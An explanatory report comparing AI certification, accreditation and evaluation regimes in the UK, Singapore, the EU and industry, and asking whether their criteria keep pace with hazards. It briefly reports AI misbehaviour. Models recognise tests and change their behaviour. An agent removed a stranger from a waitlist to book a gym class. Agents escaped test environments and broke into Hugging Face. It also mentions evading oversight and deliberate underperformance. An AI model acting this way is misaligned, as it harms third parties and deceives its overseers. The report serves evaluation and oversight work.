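# Whether AI evaluation and certification regimes track current hazards or established benchmarks

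## What AI certification and accreditation do

Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, system, organisation or person meets stated requirements. Accreditation is formal recognition that a tester, auditor or certification body is competent to do a stated range of work. Both are part of conformity assessment, which covers every way of showing that something meets stated requirements, from a laboratory test to a supplier's own declaration. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems seek certification for much the same reasons as makers of lifts or medical devices. A law or contract may require it, and a customer who cannot test the system wants assurance from someone who can.

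Each such statement depends on the regime's criteria, which are the requirements, test methods and pass marks that someone chose at some date. A competent and honest certifier can therefore issue a correct certificate without assessing a hazard (a source of possible harm from an AI system) that the criteria leave out. For AI, the question is whether the criteria follow the hazards that governments and developers now call most serious, or stay with existing tests.

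The terms come from ISO/IEC (2020), a vocabulary published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It reserves "accreditation" for bodies that assess others. Everyday usage is looser. PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a review for the British communications regulator Ofcom, uses the word for both competent assessors and products that meet a set of criteria. British law also applies it to products. The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom require certain services to use "accredited" technology, meaning technology that meets minimum standards of accuracy in detecting terrorist content or child sexual abuse. In ISO's vocabulary, that would be a certified product. Anyone told that an AI product is "accredited" therefore has to find out which sense the seller means.

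### From a hazard to a certificate

The chain begins when a legislature, ministry, industry sponsor or developer lists the harms it worries about, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice or a model helping somebody attack a computer network. Deciding what to list is a judgement, often a political one. A regime's stated risk priorities are the hazards that its own law, sponsor or official risk list names as important.

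A standard then turns worries into requirements. Technical committees write the standards at ISO and IEC, and legislators and companies also write their own requirements. ISO/IEC (2026), a guide for drafters of such documents, recommends separating the requirements for the object, the methods for a single test and the rules for the assessment as a whole. A document can easily contain requirements but no methods. For example, no laboratory can test the requirement "The chatbot shall resist misuse" until somebody decides which misuse to test, how many attempts to make and what failure rate to allow.

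The scheme owner is the person or organisation that develops and maintains the rules of a certification scheme. It can be a government agency, a trade association or a certification body. The owner chooses the requirements and test methods, so it has more power over what a certificate covers than anyone later in the process. Under ISO/IEC (2025), a draft guide to such schemes, the bodies that carry out the assessment decide whatever the owner leaves open. If the owner asks only for "appropriate security testing", the laboratory chooses the tests.

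The tester runs the method and reports a result, which applies only to the items tested. The certification body reviews that evidence, decides whether the object meets the requirements and issues the certificate, which can cover the whole object, not just the samples. The certificate by itself is not a legal guarantee. ISO does not issue certificates, so a company that claims certification "by ISO" is wrong about who certified it.

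The accreditation body, at the end of the chain, examines laboratories and certification bodies. In Britain this is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). An accreditation body's authority can come from government, contracts, scheme owners or acceptance in the market. Accreditation is not generally compulsory, and a certifier without it may still be reputable.

None of the last three parties is responsible for checking whether the criteria still suit the hazards. The certification body weighs evidence against the stated requirements, and accreditation concerns competence, impartiality and consistency in specific activities. The scheme owner remains responsible for matching the criteria to the hazards, but the 2025 draft recommends less here than one might expect. It recommends that owners monitor changes in the standards and other documents on which their scheme relies, and record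 the scheme's purpose so that somebody can check later whether the scheme still serves it. The closest it comes to recommending that owners monitor the hazards themselves is a periodic review, at no set interval, to confirm that the scheme still gives the intended assurance. The draft contains no binding requirements.

One organisation can fill several roles in a certification scheme. PUBLIC reviewed 11 schemes, including two for AI. In both AI schemes, the same organisations are listed as the source of the standard and the accreditation body (ForHumanity in one, two Singapore government agencies in the other). Organisations with both roles can change their criteria quickly, but fewer outsiders are in a position to notice if they don't.

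### What each certificate tells a buyer

People use "AI certificate" loosely for documents about an organisation's management system, a product or model, or a testing body. A general standard governs the assessors in each case. ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015) sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify management systems, meaning an organisation's arrangements for managing areas such as quality or information security. Cofrac, the French accreditation body, applies ISO/IEC 17065 to bodies that certify products, processes and services. ISO/IEC 17025 (2017) sets requirements for the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of laboratories.

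These rules are for assessors, and none sets a safety requirement for a chatbot. The current edition of 17065 dates from 2012, and the German standards institute DIN (2026) is taking comments on a replacement until 28 October 2026. The current edition's age matters less than it might seem, because the hazards and the tests for them belong in other documents.

Suppose a company called Larkfield sells a chatbot that answers patients' questions, and a hospital is considering buying it. Larkfield shows the hospital three documents. The first shows that a certification body has audited the company against a management-system standard for AI, such as ISO/IEC 42001. The second shows that another certification body has certified version 3.1 of the chatbot, after a laboratory asked it 2,000 medical questions and judged at least 95% of the answers safe. The third is the laboratory's accreditation.

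| Document | What the hospital learns | What the hospital still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Management-system certificate | Larkfield assigns responsibility for risks, keeps records and reviews incidents | Whether the chatbot's answers are safe; Larkfield may have recorded a risk and accepted it |
| Product certificate | Version 3.1 reached the pass mark on those questions | How version 3.2 behaves, whether the chatbot leaks patient records, how it fares with real patients |
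| Laboratory's accreditation | The laboratory is competent to run the tests in its scope | Whether Larkfield's chatbot is any good; whether the laboratory can run other tests |

The confusion in the first row is an old one. UKAS's *Accreditation vs certification* (2020) warns that a laboratory may hold a certificate to ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, without having shown that it can produce valid results. Accreditation to 17025 does show this. UKAS has an interest in making this distinction because accreditation is its business, but the distinction follows from what the two standards cover. UKAS also tells buyers to check the scope of accreditation, the list of tests or assessments for which the accreditation body has found a laboratory or certifier competent. If the scope of Larkfield's laboratory covers medical question-answering but not network security, its accreditation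 gives buyers no additional reason to trust its opinion on security.

A certificate for an AI product can go out of date quickly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. They expect that some audit conclusions could mislead within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and the software around it and users change their habits, and they want findings to lapse automatically once a key assumption fails. Ordinary conformity assessment already has tools for this. A certificate can carry an expiry date, or the certifier can repeat its checks at intervals, a practice known as surveillance. A scheme can also limit how much a product may change before it needs a new assessment. This limit matters much more for a chatbot that runs on another company's frequently updated model than for a lift,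 because it largely determines whether the certificate still describes the chatbot by the time a hospital reads it.

Even on the day a certificate is issued, a test of 2,000 written questions does not reproduce the conditions of a hospital ward. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) separates a system's outputs, such as test scores and refusal rates, from its outcomes, the effects on people once it is in use. Version 3.1 could pass its test and still do harm in a hospital where tired staff stop checking its answers. Brundage and colleagues describe a related mistake, the "abstraction error", in which an assessor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole system or company. Both papers argue for more third-party assessment and so have reason to emphasize the faults of current assessments, but their points still apply to any certificate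 that rests only on a test before release.

Readers also cannot tell from the word "certified" how thoroughly the assessor investigated. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading developers. The auditor relies heavily on information the company provides at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

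Many buyers will struggle to work this out alone. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 27% felt they had in-house expertise on responsible AI and 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. The sample is small and investors are not hospital managers, but they do appraise companies for a living.

### Measuring the gap between criteria and hazards

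The tests come in several forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as attack a computer network. The forms overlap, since an evaluator can build a dangerous-capability evaluation as a benchmark. But while a high score on Larkfield's medical questions is a selling point, a high score on a set of hacking tasks is a warning, and the certifier has to look next at the safeguards around the model.

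Coverage is the extent to which a regime's tests give evidence about its stated risk priorities. Suppose the owner of Larkfield's scheme named four hazards in 2024 and tested for three of them. In 2026 the owner names six, but the tests still address the same three. By a simple count, coverage has fallen from three quarters to a half, and the number of untested priorities has risen from one to three. This growing gap between the criteria and the stated risk priorities is called drift. Identifying it requires evidence from at least two dates. Someone who read only the 2026 documents would find three hazards untested but could not tell whether the scheme had fallen behind or had covered only half its priorities from the start.

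Lag is the time between someone demonstrating a hazard and a criterion for it taking effect. Lag alone does not produce drift. If a priority list gains two newly demonstrated hazards a year, and each takes 18 months to reach the criteria, the criteria will be missing about three hazards at any time (2 × 1.5 = 3). The gap grows only if hazards arrive faster or the criteria take longer. A regime can therefore be permanently late without drifting, though hospitals can still be exposed to the missing hazards.

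Counts like these are crude. They treat a nuisance and a catastrophe as equals, and they give full credit for a weak test.

### How criteria fail

Some criteria never matched the regime's priorities. For example, a scheme owner may announce a concern about cyberattacks but build the scheme from accuracy tests because those were already available. Showing this mismatch requires the first edition of the criteria and the priority list from the same date. Today's list may include hazards that the regime had not yet named, and it would be unfair to blame the owner for omitting them. Documents from that one date are enough, provided they survive, so the recommended record of a scheme's purpose would be useful here.

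Other criteria matched current hazards at first but later fell behind. Showing this requires a good fit at one date and a worse fit at a later one, with the same regime compared against the same kind of hazard list each time. If an analyst compared the 2024 criteria with a government's list and the 2026 criteria with a developer's, the apparent drift could come entirely from the difference between the lists. A new edition doesn't show that the criteria have kept up either, because a committee can revise a document thoroughly without adding a hazard.

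The amount of detail the owner writes into a scheme probably affects its risk of falling behind. According to the draft ISO/IEC guide, very detailed rules make assessments consistent but can delay improvement, while general rules are flexible but let results vary between assessors. PUBLIC likewise judged third-party schemes less adaptable in fast-moving markets because of the number of parties and the specific rules, but this is weak evidence because it rests on seven weeks of desk research. General rules also make drift harder to detect, because if the criteria require only "appropriate testing", an analyst has to read the laboratory's reports to learn which hazards it examined.

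The remaining failure is a criterion that names the right hazard but tests for it badly. Comparing documents will not reveal this, because the hazard appears in both the list and the criteria. The evidence has to come from the test itself: systems that passed and then caused the harm it tested for, two tests of the same hazard that disagree, or a demonstration that a developer can raise the score without making the system safer. Laboratories address part of this through method validation, which shows that a method is fit for its purpose. AI adds an unusual difficulty. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that more capable models are increasingly able to detect a test and adjust their behaviour, so a good result may show little more than how the model behaves when tested.

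A test can also become less informative as models change. If models could not recognise a safety test in 2024 but can in 2026, the test now gives much less evidence about its hazard than it once did. Coverage has dropped even though the priority list and the text of the criteria have not changed. This is also drift, and an analyst can detect it only by checking the test against newer models.

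## How certification and accreditation schemes for AI choose what to test

Most voluntary schemes for AI assess applications, meaning finished products such as Larkfield's chatbot that a company builds on a large language model, usually another company's. Larkfield can test whether its chatbot recommends wrong doses or leaks patient records. It cannot easily find out whether the underlying model could help somebody make a biological weapon, because the model's developer controls the training, the safeguards and access to any version without safeguards. A scheme for applications can therefore reasonably leave catastrophic risks to whoever tests the model, and many of these schemes never claimed to cover them.

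Applications still need tests of their own. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standing instructions, document look-up and filters a company adds around a model affect how safe the product is. Tests of the bare model miss these parts. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a pilot that paired 17 companies deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms to get practical experience of such tests. The report notes that a clinical application can tolerate fewer errors than a customer-service chatbot, so a single pass mark for both makes little sense.

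The schemes differ most in who picks the hazards, and several leave much of that choice to the company under assessment.

### ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the risks to the organisation

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. An organisation that adopts it identifies its own AI risks, decides which to treat and chooses controls for them. The auditor checks that the organisation followed this process and operates the controls it chose. The standard doesn't specify a test for chatbots or list hazards that every organisation must test for.

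This can bring a new hazard under the standard very quickly. Suppose researchers show that a new kind of hidden instruction makes medical chatbots reveal patient records. Larkfield can add the hazard to its risk register the next day, without waiting for a committee. But Larkfield can also fail to add it. A good auditor would ask how the company looks for new risks, yet might accept the answer without learning about this one. Two companies can hold the same certificate after examining quite different hazards, so comparing editions of 42001 reveals little about drift. The evidence is in the companies' risk registers, which they have little reason to publish.

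As with other management systems, certificates run on a three-year cycle with surveillance audits at least once a year. ISO reviews each standard at least every five years. Five years would be a long time between reviews of a list of hazards, but the interval matters less for a standard that doesn't contain one.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for the certification bodies that carry out these audits. City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world's first global standard* quotes the British Standards Institution (BSI), which argues that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance, that many of them are AI developers themselves, and that buyers risk a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI sells certification, so it gains if buyers distrust its unaccredited competitors, but the worry about developers assessing AI is still reasonable. The new standard should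 make audits more consistent, but it does not add any hazards to risk registers.

Accrediting certification bodies took time, even though there were no test methods to validate. UKAS ran a pilot for bodies seeking accreditation to certify against ISO/IEC 42001, with seven in the first tranche and 12 more applicants waiting. BSI (2025) announced on 17 November 2025 that it was the first to receive this accreditation from UKAS, almost two years after the standard was published.

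### BSI's own schemes test quality more than misuse

BSI launched three further schemes on 14 October 2026. Its AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models is the closest of them to an ordinary product test. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, it can measure whether a finished application's answers are correct, factually consistent, relevant to the context and free of toxic language, and how well the application summarises documents. The customer receives an independent evaluation of strengths and areas for improvement. Biometric Update mentions no common pass mark and no certificate.

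Correctness is a safety matter for Larkfield because a wrong dose can injure a patient, so a hospital would learn something useful from such a test. But the reported list doesn't include data leakage, bias, or resistance to deliberate attempts to get round the chatbot's rules. Larkfield could therefore receive a favourable report on a chatbot that discloses patient records when a request is worded to evade those rules.

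The list also matches what evaluators have long known how to score. For example, ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference text, dates from 2004. BSI may well use newer methods, and old methods can be good. But a scheme owner who starts from properties with familiar scoring methods will tend to produce a list like this one, and will need a separate reason to add hazards that are harder to score.

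BSI's AI Risk Management Assessment applies the process approach to a single product. It draws on two general frameworks, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO/IEC 23894, to examine how well a developer identifies, controls and manages the product's risks. A successful developer gets a certificate, a technical report and the right to display the BSI Mark of Trust. A buyer who sees the mark beside a chatbot could easily conclude that BSI has certified its answers as safe.

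In the remaining scheme, BSI assesses biometric systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as remote identification and emotion recognition. The legislature chose the requirements, and BSI follows the procedure in the Act. It reviews the technical documentation, the developer's quality system and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and datasets. The scheme is a pilot that only prepares developers for the formal assessment, because the EU has not yet designated BSI to issue formal certificates.

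BSI promotes the schemes with a FocalData survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more after outside validation. In BSI's own research, only 28% of leaders knew which data sources were used to train or deploy their AI models. Leaders who don't know this are unlikely to notice which hazards a validation left out.

### Singapore accredits testers against a Starter Kit

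Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) opened on 14 October 2026. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), had planned to open it by the end of September. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) names the first five accredited firms as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Each firm's accreditation covers specific testing competencies and lasts one year. It does not cover the products the firm tests.

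AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out criteria for a testing firm's track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore. Assessors also check the testing services the firm claims to offer against published guidelines, such as IMDA's Starter Kit. There are no fees, which should help small specialist firms.

The foundation excludes three kinds of risk from the programme's scope: emergent risks, differences between deployments, and risks from integration with third-party systems. It does not define "emergent", but the word would ordinarily mean any risk that appears after the foundation has settled the scope. Excluding these risks is reasonable, because no tester can promise to find hazards that nobody has described. Excluding integration risks is more of a problem, because an AI agent (a system that uses tools and carries out tasks for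 its user) does much of its work in other companies' systems, where much of the harm can happen.

Changes to the scope apply to an accredited firm when it renews its accreditation. If the foundation added a hazard in November 2026, a firm accredited in October could work under the old scope for another 11 months.

For the moment, then, much depends on the guidelines. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), released in January, covers five risks:

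- hallucination and inaccuracy, where the application makes things up or gets them wrong;
- bias in decision making;
- undesirable content, such as hate speech or help with crime;
- data leakage;
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to override the application's safety rules.

IMDA describes these as the five most common risks that companies face from LLM applications. Selecting by frequency favours everyday failures over rare and severe ones, although IMDA also asks companies to consider severity when they choose among the five. IMDA knew about the rarer risks, since the resources it lists include a 2023 catalogue of LLM evaluations with a category for extreme risks. Concentrating on common failures is defensible for a kit aimed at companies that run chatbots.

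IMDA's kit lists chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as an example of undesirable content. A tester would check whether the application answers questions about them, which is much narrower than checking whether the model knows enough to help a determined person. IMDA largely leaves testing of the model itself to others. It recommends that companies use the developer's own test results when they judge how likely a risk is, and warns that fine-tuning (further training on new data) can erode a model's safeguards.

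#### Companies choose the risks and the pass mark

A company does not have to treat all five risks as equally important. IMDA gives the example of a medical chatbot for internal use that summarises patients' histories and suggests how urgently they need care. Inaccuracy is a concern, and so is bias, because the chatbot might recommend less care for some groups. Leakage and adversarial prompts matter less because outsiders cannot reach the chatbot. Larkfield's chatbot answers patients directly, so the same reasoning would make both of those risks more important. The method is sensible, but two testers with the same accreditation can test quite different things.

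Each company also sets its own threshold. IMDA recommends fixing it before the test, so that nobody moves it after seeing a bad score, but allows companies to lower it afterwards if they document a good reason, such as an extra safeguard downstream. One of its examples is Litmus, a service that tests Singapore government chatbots with 1,600 prompts and has a default threshold of 95% safe responses. At that threshold, a chatbot could give 80 unsafe responses and still pass. However, GovTech, the government agency that runs Litmus, requires an investigation of even a single failure on high-stakes subjects.

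For illegal content such as terrorist material, and for topics such as self-harm, IMDA recommends a threshold of zero failures, the kit's strictest rule. But a chatbot that gives no unsafe answer to 100 prompts could still have a true failure rate of almost 3%, at 95% confidence (because 0.97 to the power of 100 is about 0.05). This calculation assumes that the 100 prompts are a random sample of what attackers would try. IMDA acknowledges that an application with a perfect score may still produce such content in unusual cases.

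#### How the kit changes

An earlier version of the kit described in AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* covered four risks. Version 1.0 added bias in decision making, which filled a gap that had been there from the start. It is hard to call bias a new hazard, since the foundation's 2023 toolkit for older kinds of AI already tested for fairness.

More than 60 companies gave feedback on the draft. IMDA thanks AIDX, Resaro and Vulcan among its contributors, and all three are now accredited by a programme that uses the kit. Few people outside such firms know how to test these applications, so it made sense to consult them. But testing firms benefit from criteria that match the services they already sell. So far nothing suggests that this distorted the kit, and the contributors also include a hospital, banks, ministries and an airline.

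Version 1.0 left AI agents to future work. Nine months later, on the day AI TAP opened, IMDA released a separate kit for them. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, reports that testers using it look at which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, what it decided and whether it stayed within its permissions. This change of method matters because an agent can reach the right result by unacceptable means. In one case that IMDA's chief executive cited, an agent trying to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist, which a test of the final output would have recorded as a successful booking.

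Cases like this also weaken the argument for leaving severe hazards to the model's developer. Whether the gym agent could do harm depended on its tools and access, and the company that deploys an agent usually decides much of that.

It is less clear how far the five accredited firms can test agents. The programme's criteria give the January kit only as an example, so the foundation is free to use the October one too. Its pilot work had already included some agents. A company that wants its agent tested should ask the firm whether its accreditation covers agents.

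Singapore also has concerns that neither kit was designed to address. The minister announced AI TAP in May at a conference on AI safety research. According to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026), researchers there were updating a list of priorities to include managing the risks of agents and stronger safeguards for powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. There is now a kit for agents but not for open-weight safeguards, though these are mainly the responsibility of the model's developer.

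### What the recommended benchmarks leave out

IMDA's kit includes a list of "core benchmarks" that companies can use without designing their own tests. The January list has ten, six of which were still in development at the time. Five of those six were IMDA's own tests of knowledge or undesirable content for Singapore and Southeast Asia. The list has no benchmark for bias or data leakage because IMDA considers both too dependent on the application. The only finished benchmark for undesirable content was AILuminate 1.0, from the industry consortium MLCommons, and IMDA recommends it for Western contexts.

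IMDA commissioned tests for local needs and suggested two smaller Singaporean benchmarks to use in the meantime. But a company that wanted a ready-made test in early 2026 had few to choose from, so it could easily adopt AILuminate's categories as its list of hazards.

*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) cites AILuminate as an example of standardised safety testing across twelve hazard categories. Five concern crime and weapons: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons. The others are suicide and self-harm, hate, sexual content, privacy, defamation, intellectual property, and specialised advice on topics such as health and law.

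The benchmark's twelve categories cover a broad range of hazards for a chatbot, some of them severe, but all concern what a system writes in reply to a person. A request for malware could fall under non-violent crimes, but no category fits an agent that breaks into a network on its own initiative. The benchmark also measures a model's willingness to give harmful answers more than its ability. A model might refuse every question about weapons in the test and still hold dangerous knowledge that a more skilful attacker could extract. MLCommons is building a separate benchmark for such attacks, and by January it had published results from version 0.5 but had not released the benchmark itself.

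Many testers know that standard datasets are not enough. In The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), Vulcan's co-founder Alex Leung says that many testers only run open-source benchmarks or generic attack prompts against a client's system. He considers this a useful start but insufficient. Vulcan sells customised testing, so he has a commercial interest in this view.

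A case in IMDA's kit from another testing company, the British firm Advai, supports him. Advai tested CheckMate, a WhatsApp service that checks possible scams. It used 300 samples from one public benchmark and 100 from another for a quick first look, then wrote 386 custom prompts using techniques such as doctored content and subtle imitations of scams. The custom tests proved essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate. The case shows that customised testing needs people to write the attacks and expert reviewers to judge the results, but it doesn't show how often standard benchmarks miss serious problems.

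### Security testers and AI agents

CREST, an international non-profit that accredits cybersecurity firms, now accredits firms that test the security of generative AI. Its criteria grew out of commercial demand. In Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, chief executive Nick Benson says that CREST's members needed better evidence of their AI-testing credentials as their clients adopted AI. Applicants must hold or apply for CREST's existing accreditation in penetration testing, which involves attacking a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses.

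CREST assesses a firm's expertise, methods, tools, quality controls and standards of evidence. The accreditation covers the whole system around the model: prompts, document retrieval, memory, plugins, the software that coordinates these parts, and downstream systems that act on the AI's output. Its scope is wider than AI TAP's because it includes the connections to other systems, but it covers a narrower range of failures, since security testers mainly look for ways an attacker could subvert a system. They may never examine a chatbot that gives dangerously wrong advice to an honest patient, or an agent that exceeds its instructions with no attacker involved.

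CREST has a second AI accreditation with a similar name, which covers how firms use AI in their own penetration testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists ten firms that hold it. A hospital hiring one of these firms because of this accreditation would still need evidence that the firm can test a chatbot.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. Sensiba (2026), an American accounting firm that audits against the standard, describes an assessment in two parts. An independent auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and AIUC runs technical tests with thousands of adversarial prompts. This gives a buyer much more evidence about how an agent behaves than an ISO 42001 certificate would, but the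 number of prompts does not show which hazards they cover.

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests and accredits the auditors. Sensiba received full accreditation only after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, a company that makes AI for customer service. Like other organisations that fill several roles in a scheme, AIUC can revise its standard quickly, but few outsiders can check whether it does.

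AIUC-1's claim of quarterly revisions is worth checking and should be treated as unconfirmed for now. Looking for a response to a hazard with a known date would be a better check than counting entries in the change log. Chee reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped their testing environment and broken into the software repository Hugging Face. If AIUC-1's editions since then test whether an agent stays inside its permitted environment, and earlier editions did not, the revisions are following the hazards.

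### Revision and renewal

ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* raises the worry that AI certification standards could become too static for such a fast-changing field. Certificate terms can add to the delay, because a revised criterion may not apply to existing holders until they renew. If a scheme revises its criteria once a year and its certificates last a year, a hazard that researchers demonstrate just after one revision might not enter the criteria for almost 12 months, and some holders might not face the new test for almost 12 months after that. The longest delay is therefore roughly the sum of the two periods, unless the scheme applies changes to existing holders sooner.

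Few of these schemes have published enough information for a buyer to make that calculation. In the table, "not stated" means the launch announcements and press coverage contain no figure.

| Scheme | Hazards tested | Revision interval | Certificate life |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (with 42006 for its auditors) | None directly; the auditor checks how the organisation handles the risks it identified | ISO review at least every five years | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits |
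| BSI, biometric AI (pilot) | High-risk biometric systems, against the EU AI Act's requirements | Depends on changes to the Act | No formal certificate until the EU designates BSI |
| BSI, LLM performance | Incorrect, inconsistent or irrelevant answers; toxicity; poor summaries | Not stated | Evaluation report; no certificate mentioned |
| BSI, AI risk management | None directly; BSI checks how the developer manages the product's risks | Not stated | Not stated |
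| Singapore's AI TAP (accredits testers) | Depends on the firm's scope; the Starter Kit covers inaccuracy, bias, undesirable content, data leakage and adversarial prompts | No fixed interval; updates apply at renewal | 12 months |
| CREST, security testing of AI (accredits testers) | Attacks through prompts, retrieval, memory, tools and connected systems | Not stated | Not stated |
| AIUC-1 | Security, safety and reliability failures of AI agents | Quarterly by claim, unconfirmed | Not stated |

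## What laws say an AI evaluation must cover

Most of the voluntary schemes leave testing for the most severe hazards to the developer of the underlying model. Laws differ on whether that developer must do it. The European Union names the hazards and requires state-of-the-art tests, but does not list the tests. California will designate auditors and let them propose their own tests. China publishes a list of risks, a minimum number of test questions and a pass mark.

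Loss of control is a useful hazard for comparing these laws. It occurs when an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set, in ways they cannot readily stop. The Governor of California, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cited dozens of recent incidents that fit this definition, in which AI models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. A law that tracks current hazards should require someone to test for loss of control.

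### The EU names four risks

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market. Providers can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code's chapter on severe risks, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four that every signatory has to assess:

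- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model makes such attacks or accidents much easier or more harmful;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated attacks on computer systems;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Larkfield, which builds its chatbot on somebody else's model, would not be among them.

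Signatories must also look for risks beyond the four that the Code specifies. They start from five broad types of risk (to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and take account of incidents, near misses and information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A company's assessment can therefore cover a hazard that nobody foresaw in 2025, without any change to the Code.

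For each of the four named risks, a company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. For any other risk, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

An agent that breaks out of its test environment falls under the EU Code's category of loss of control. The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes a model's ability to evade human oversight, copy itself or recognise an evaluation. The drafters named this hazard about a year before the incidents of summer 2026.

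#### Who decides what is state of the art

Signatories must test for each risk with methods that are at least state of the art. The Code's examples include benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations and human uplift studies (experiments on how much a model helps people do something dangerous), but it prescribes none of them. It is more specific about quality, requiring evaluators to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could and to reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to look for behaviour that nobody predicted. The drafters considered at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

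The Code's glossary defines best practice as whatever the providers of these models accept as the best method at the time, and "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology" beyond that. This leaves largely open which methods qualify, so the provider first chooses one, records why it considers the method good enough, and gives the AI Office its reasons on request. The AI Office can disagree, and a court might eventually have to decide, but the Code does not require anyone to publish a list of qualifying methods.

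This has an advantage over a fixed test, because the requirement can become stricter without an amendment. Suppose a provider tests its model's hacking ability in March with the best available method, and researchers publish a much better one in June. If the new method casts serious doubt on the provider's case that the risk is acceptable, the provider has to update its report to the AI Office. A serious incident involving a similar model can also require an update. Even without such a trigger, the provider must send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

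But "state of the art" is relative to what others can do, so a current test may still be a poor one. If the best available test for loss of control produces weak evidence, a provider complies by running that test well. The Code partly compensates by requiring a safety margin that accounts for the limits of the evaluations.

#### An exemption that rests on benchmarks

Benchmark scores matter most in deciding which models can skip part of the procedure. A provider needs no independent external evaluation of a new model for a given risk if it can treat the model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model it knows well. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference on light-weight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.

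This sensibly spares a smaller version of an existing model weeks of repeated tests. It becomes less reliable as a benchmark approaches saturation, where the best models all score too high to be distinguished. Two models that both score 99% on a set of hacking tasks look equally dangerous, even if one could attack much harder targets.

The Code contains some protection against this mistake. The benchmarks must be state of the art, and a saturated one arguably isn't. The provider must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. It has to justify all this to the AI Office. But the justification depends on what the provider knows and foresees, and the exemption removes the outside evaluator who might have found something the provider missed.

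The reference model may not have been thoroughly assessed either. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference without going through the full procedure, as long as the provider has enough information about it and no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A provider could therefore compare a new model with an old one that nobody had tested for loss of control.

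#### Presumption of conformity

In EU product law, harmonised standards are written by European standards bodies at the European Commission's request and then listed by the Commission in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities treat its product as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The company therefore has little legal reason to look for hazards outside the standard.

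Article 55 of the AI Act lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard for their duties. Only the standard would give them a presumption of conformity, and only for the duties it covered. The standard would have to either repeat "state of the art", which would leave more flexibility, or specify methods, which would make evaluations more consistent.

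The Act sets separate requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those for biometric identification, and the Commission planned on harmonised standards for these from the start. In 2023 it asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards, but they missed the original deadline of April 2025. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covers quality management, which concerns how a developer organises its work more than how its system behaves. Until the Commission lists a standard in the Official Journal, developers cannot rely on a presumption of conformity and must argue from the Act's general requirements.

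#### Reviewing the Code

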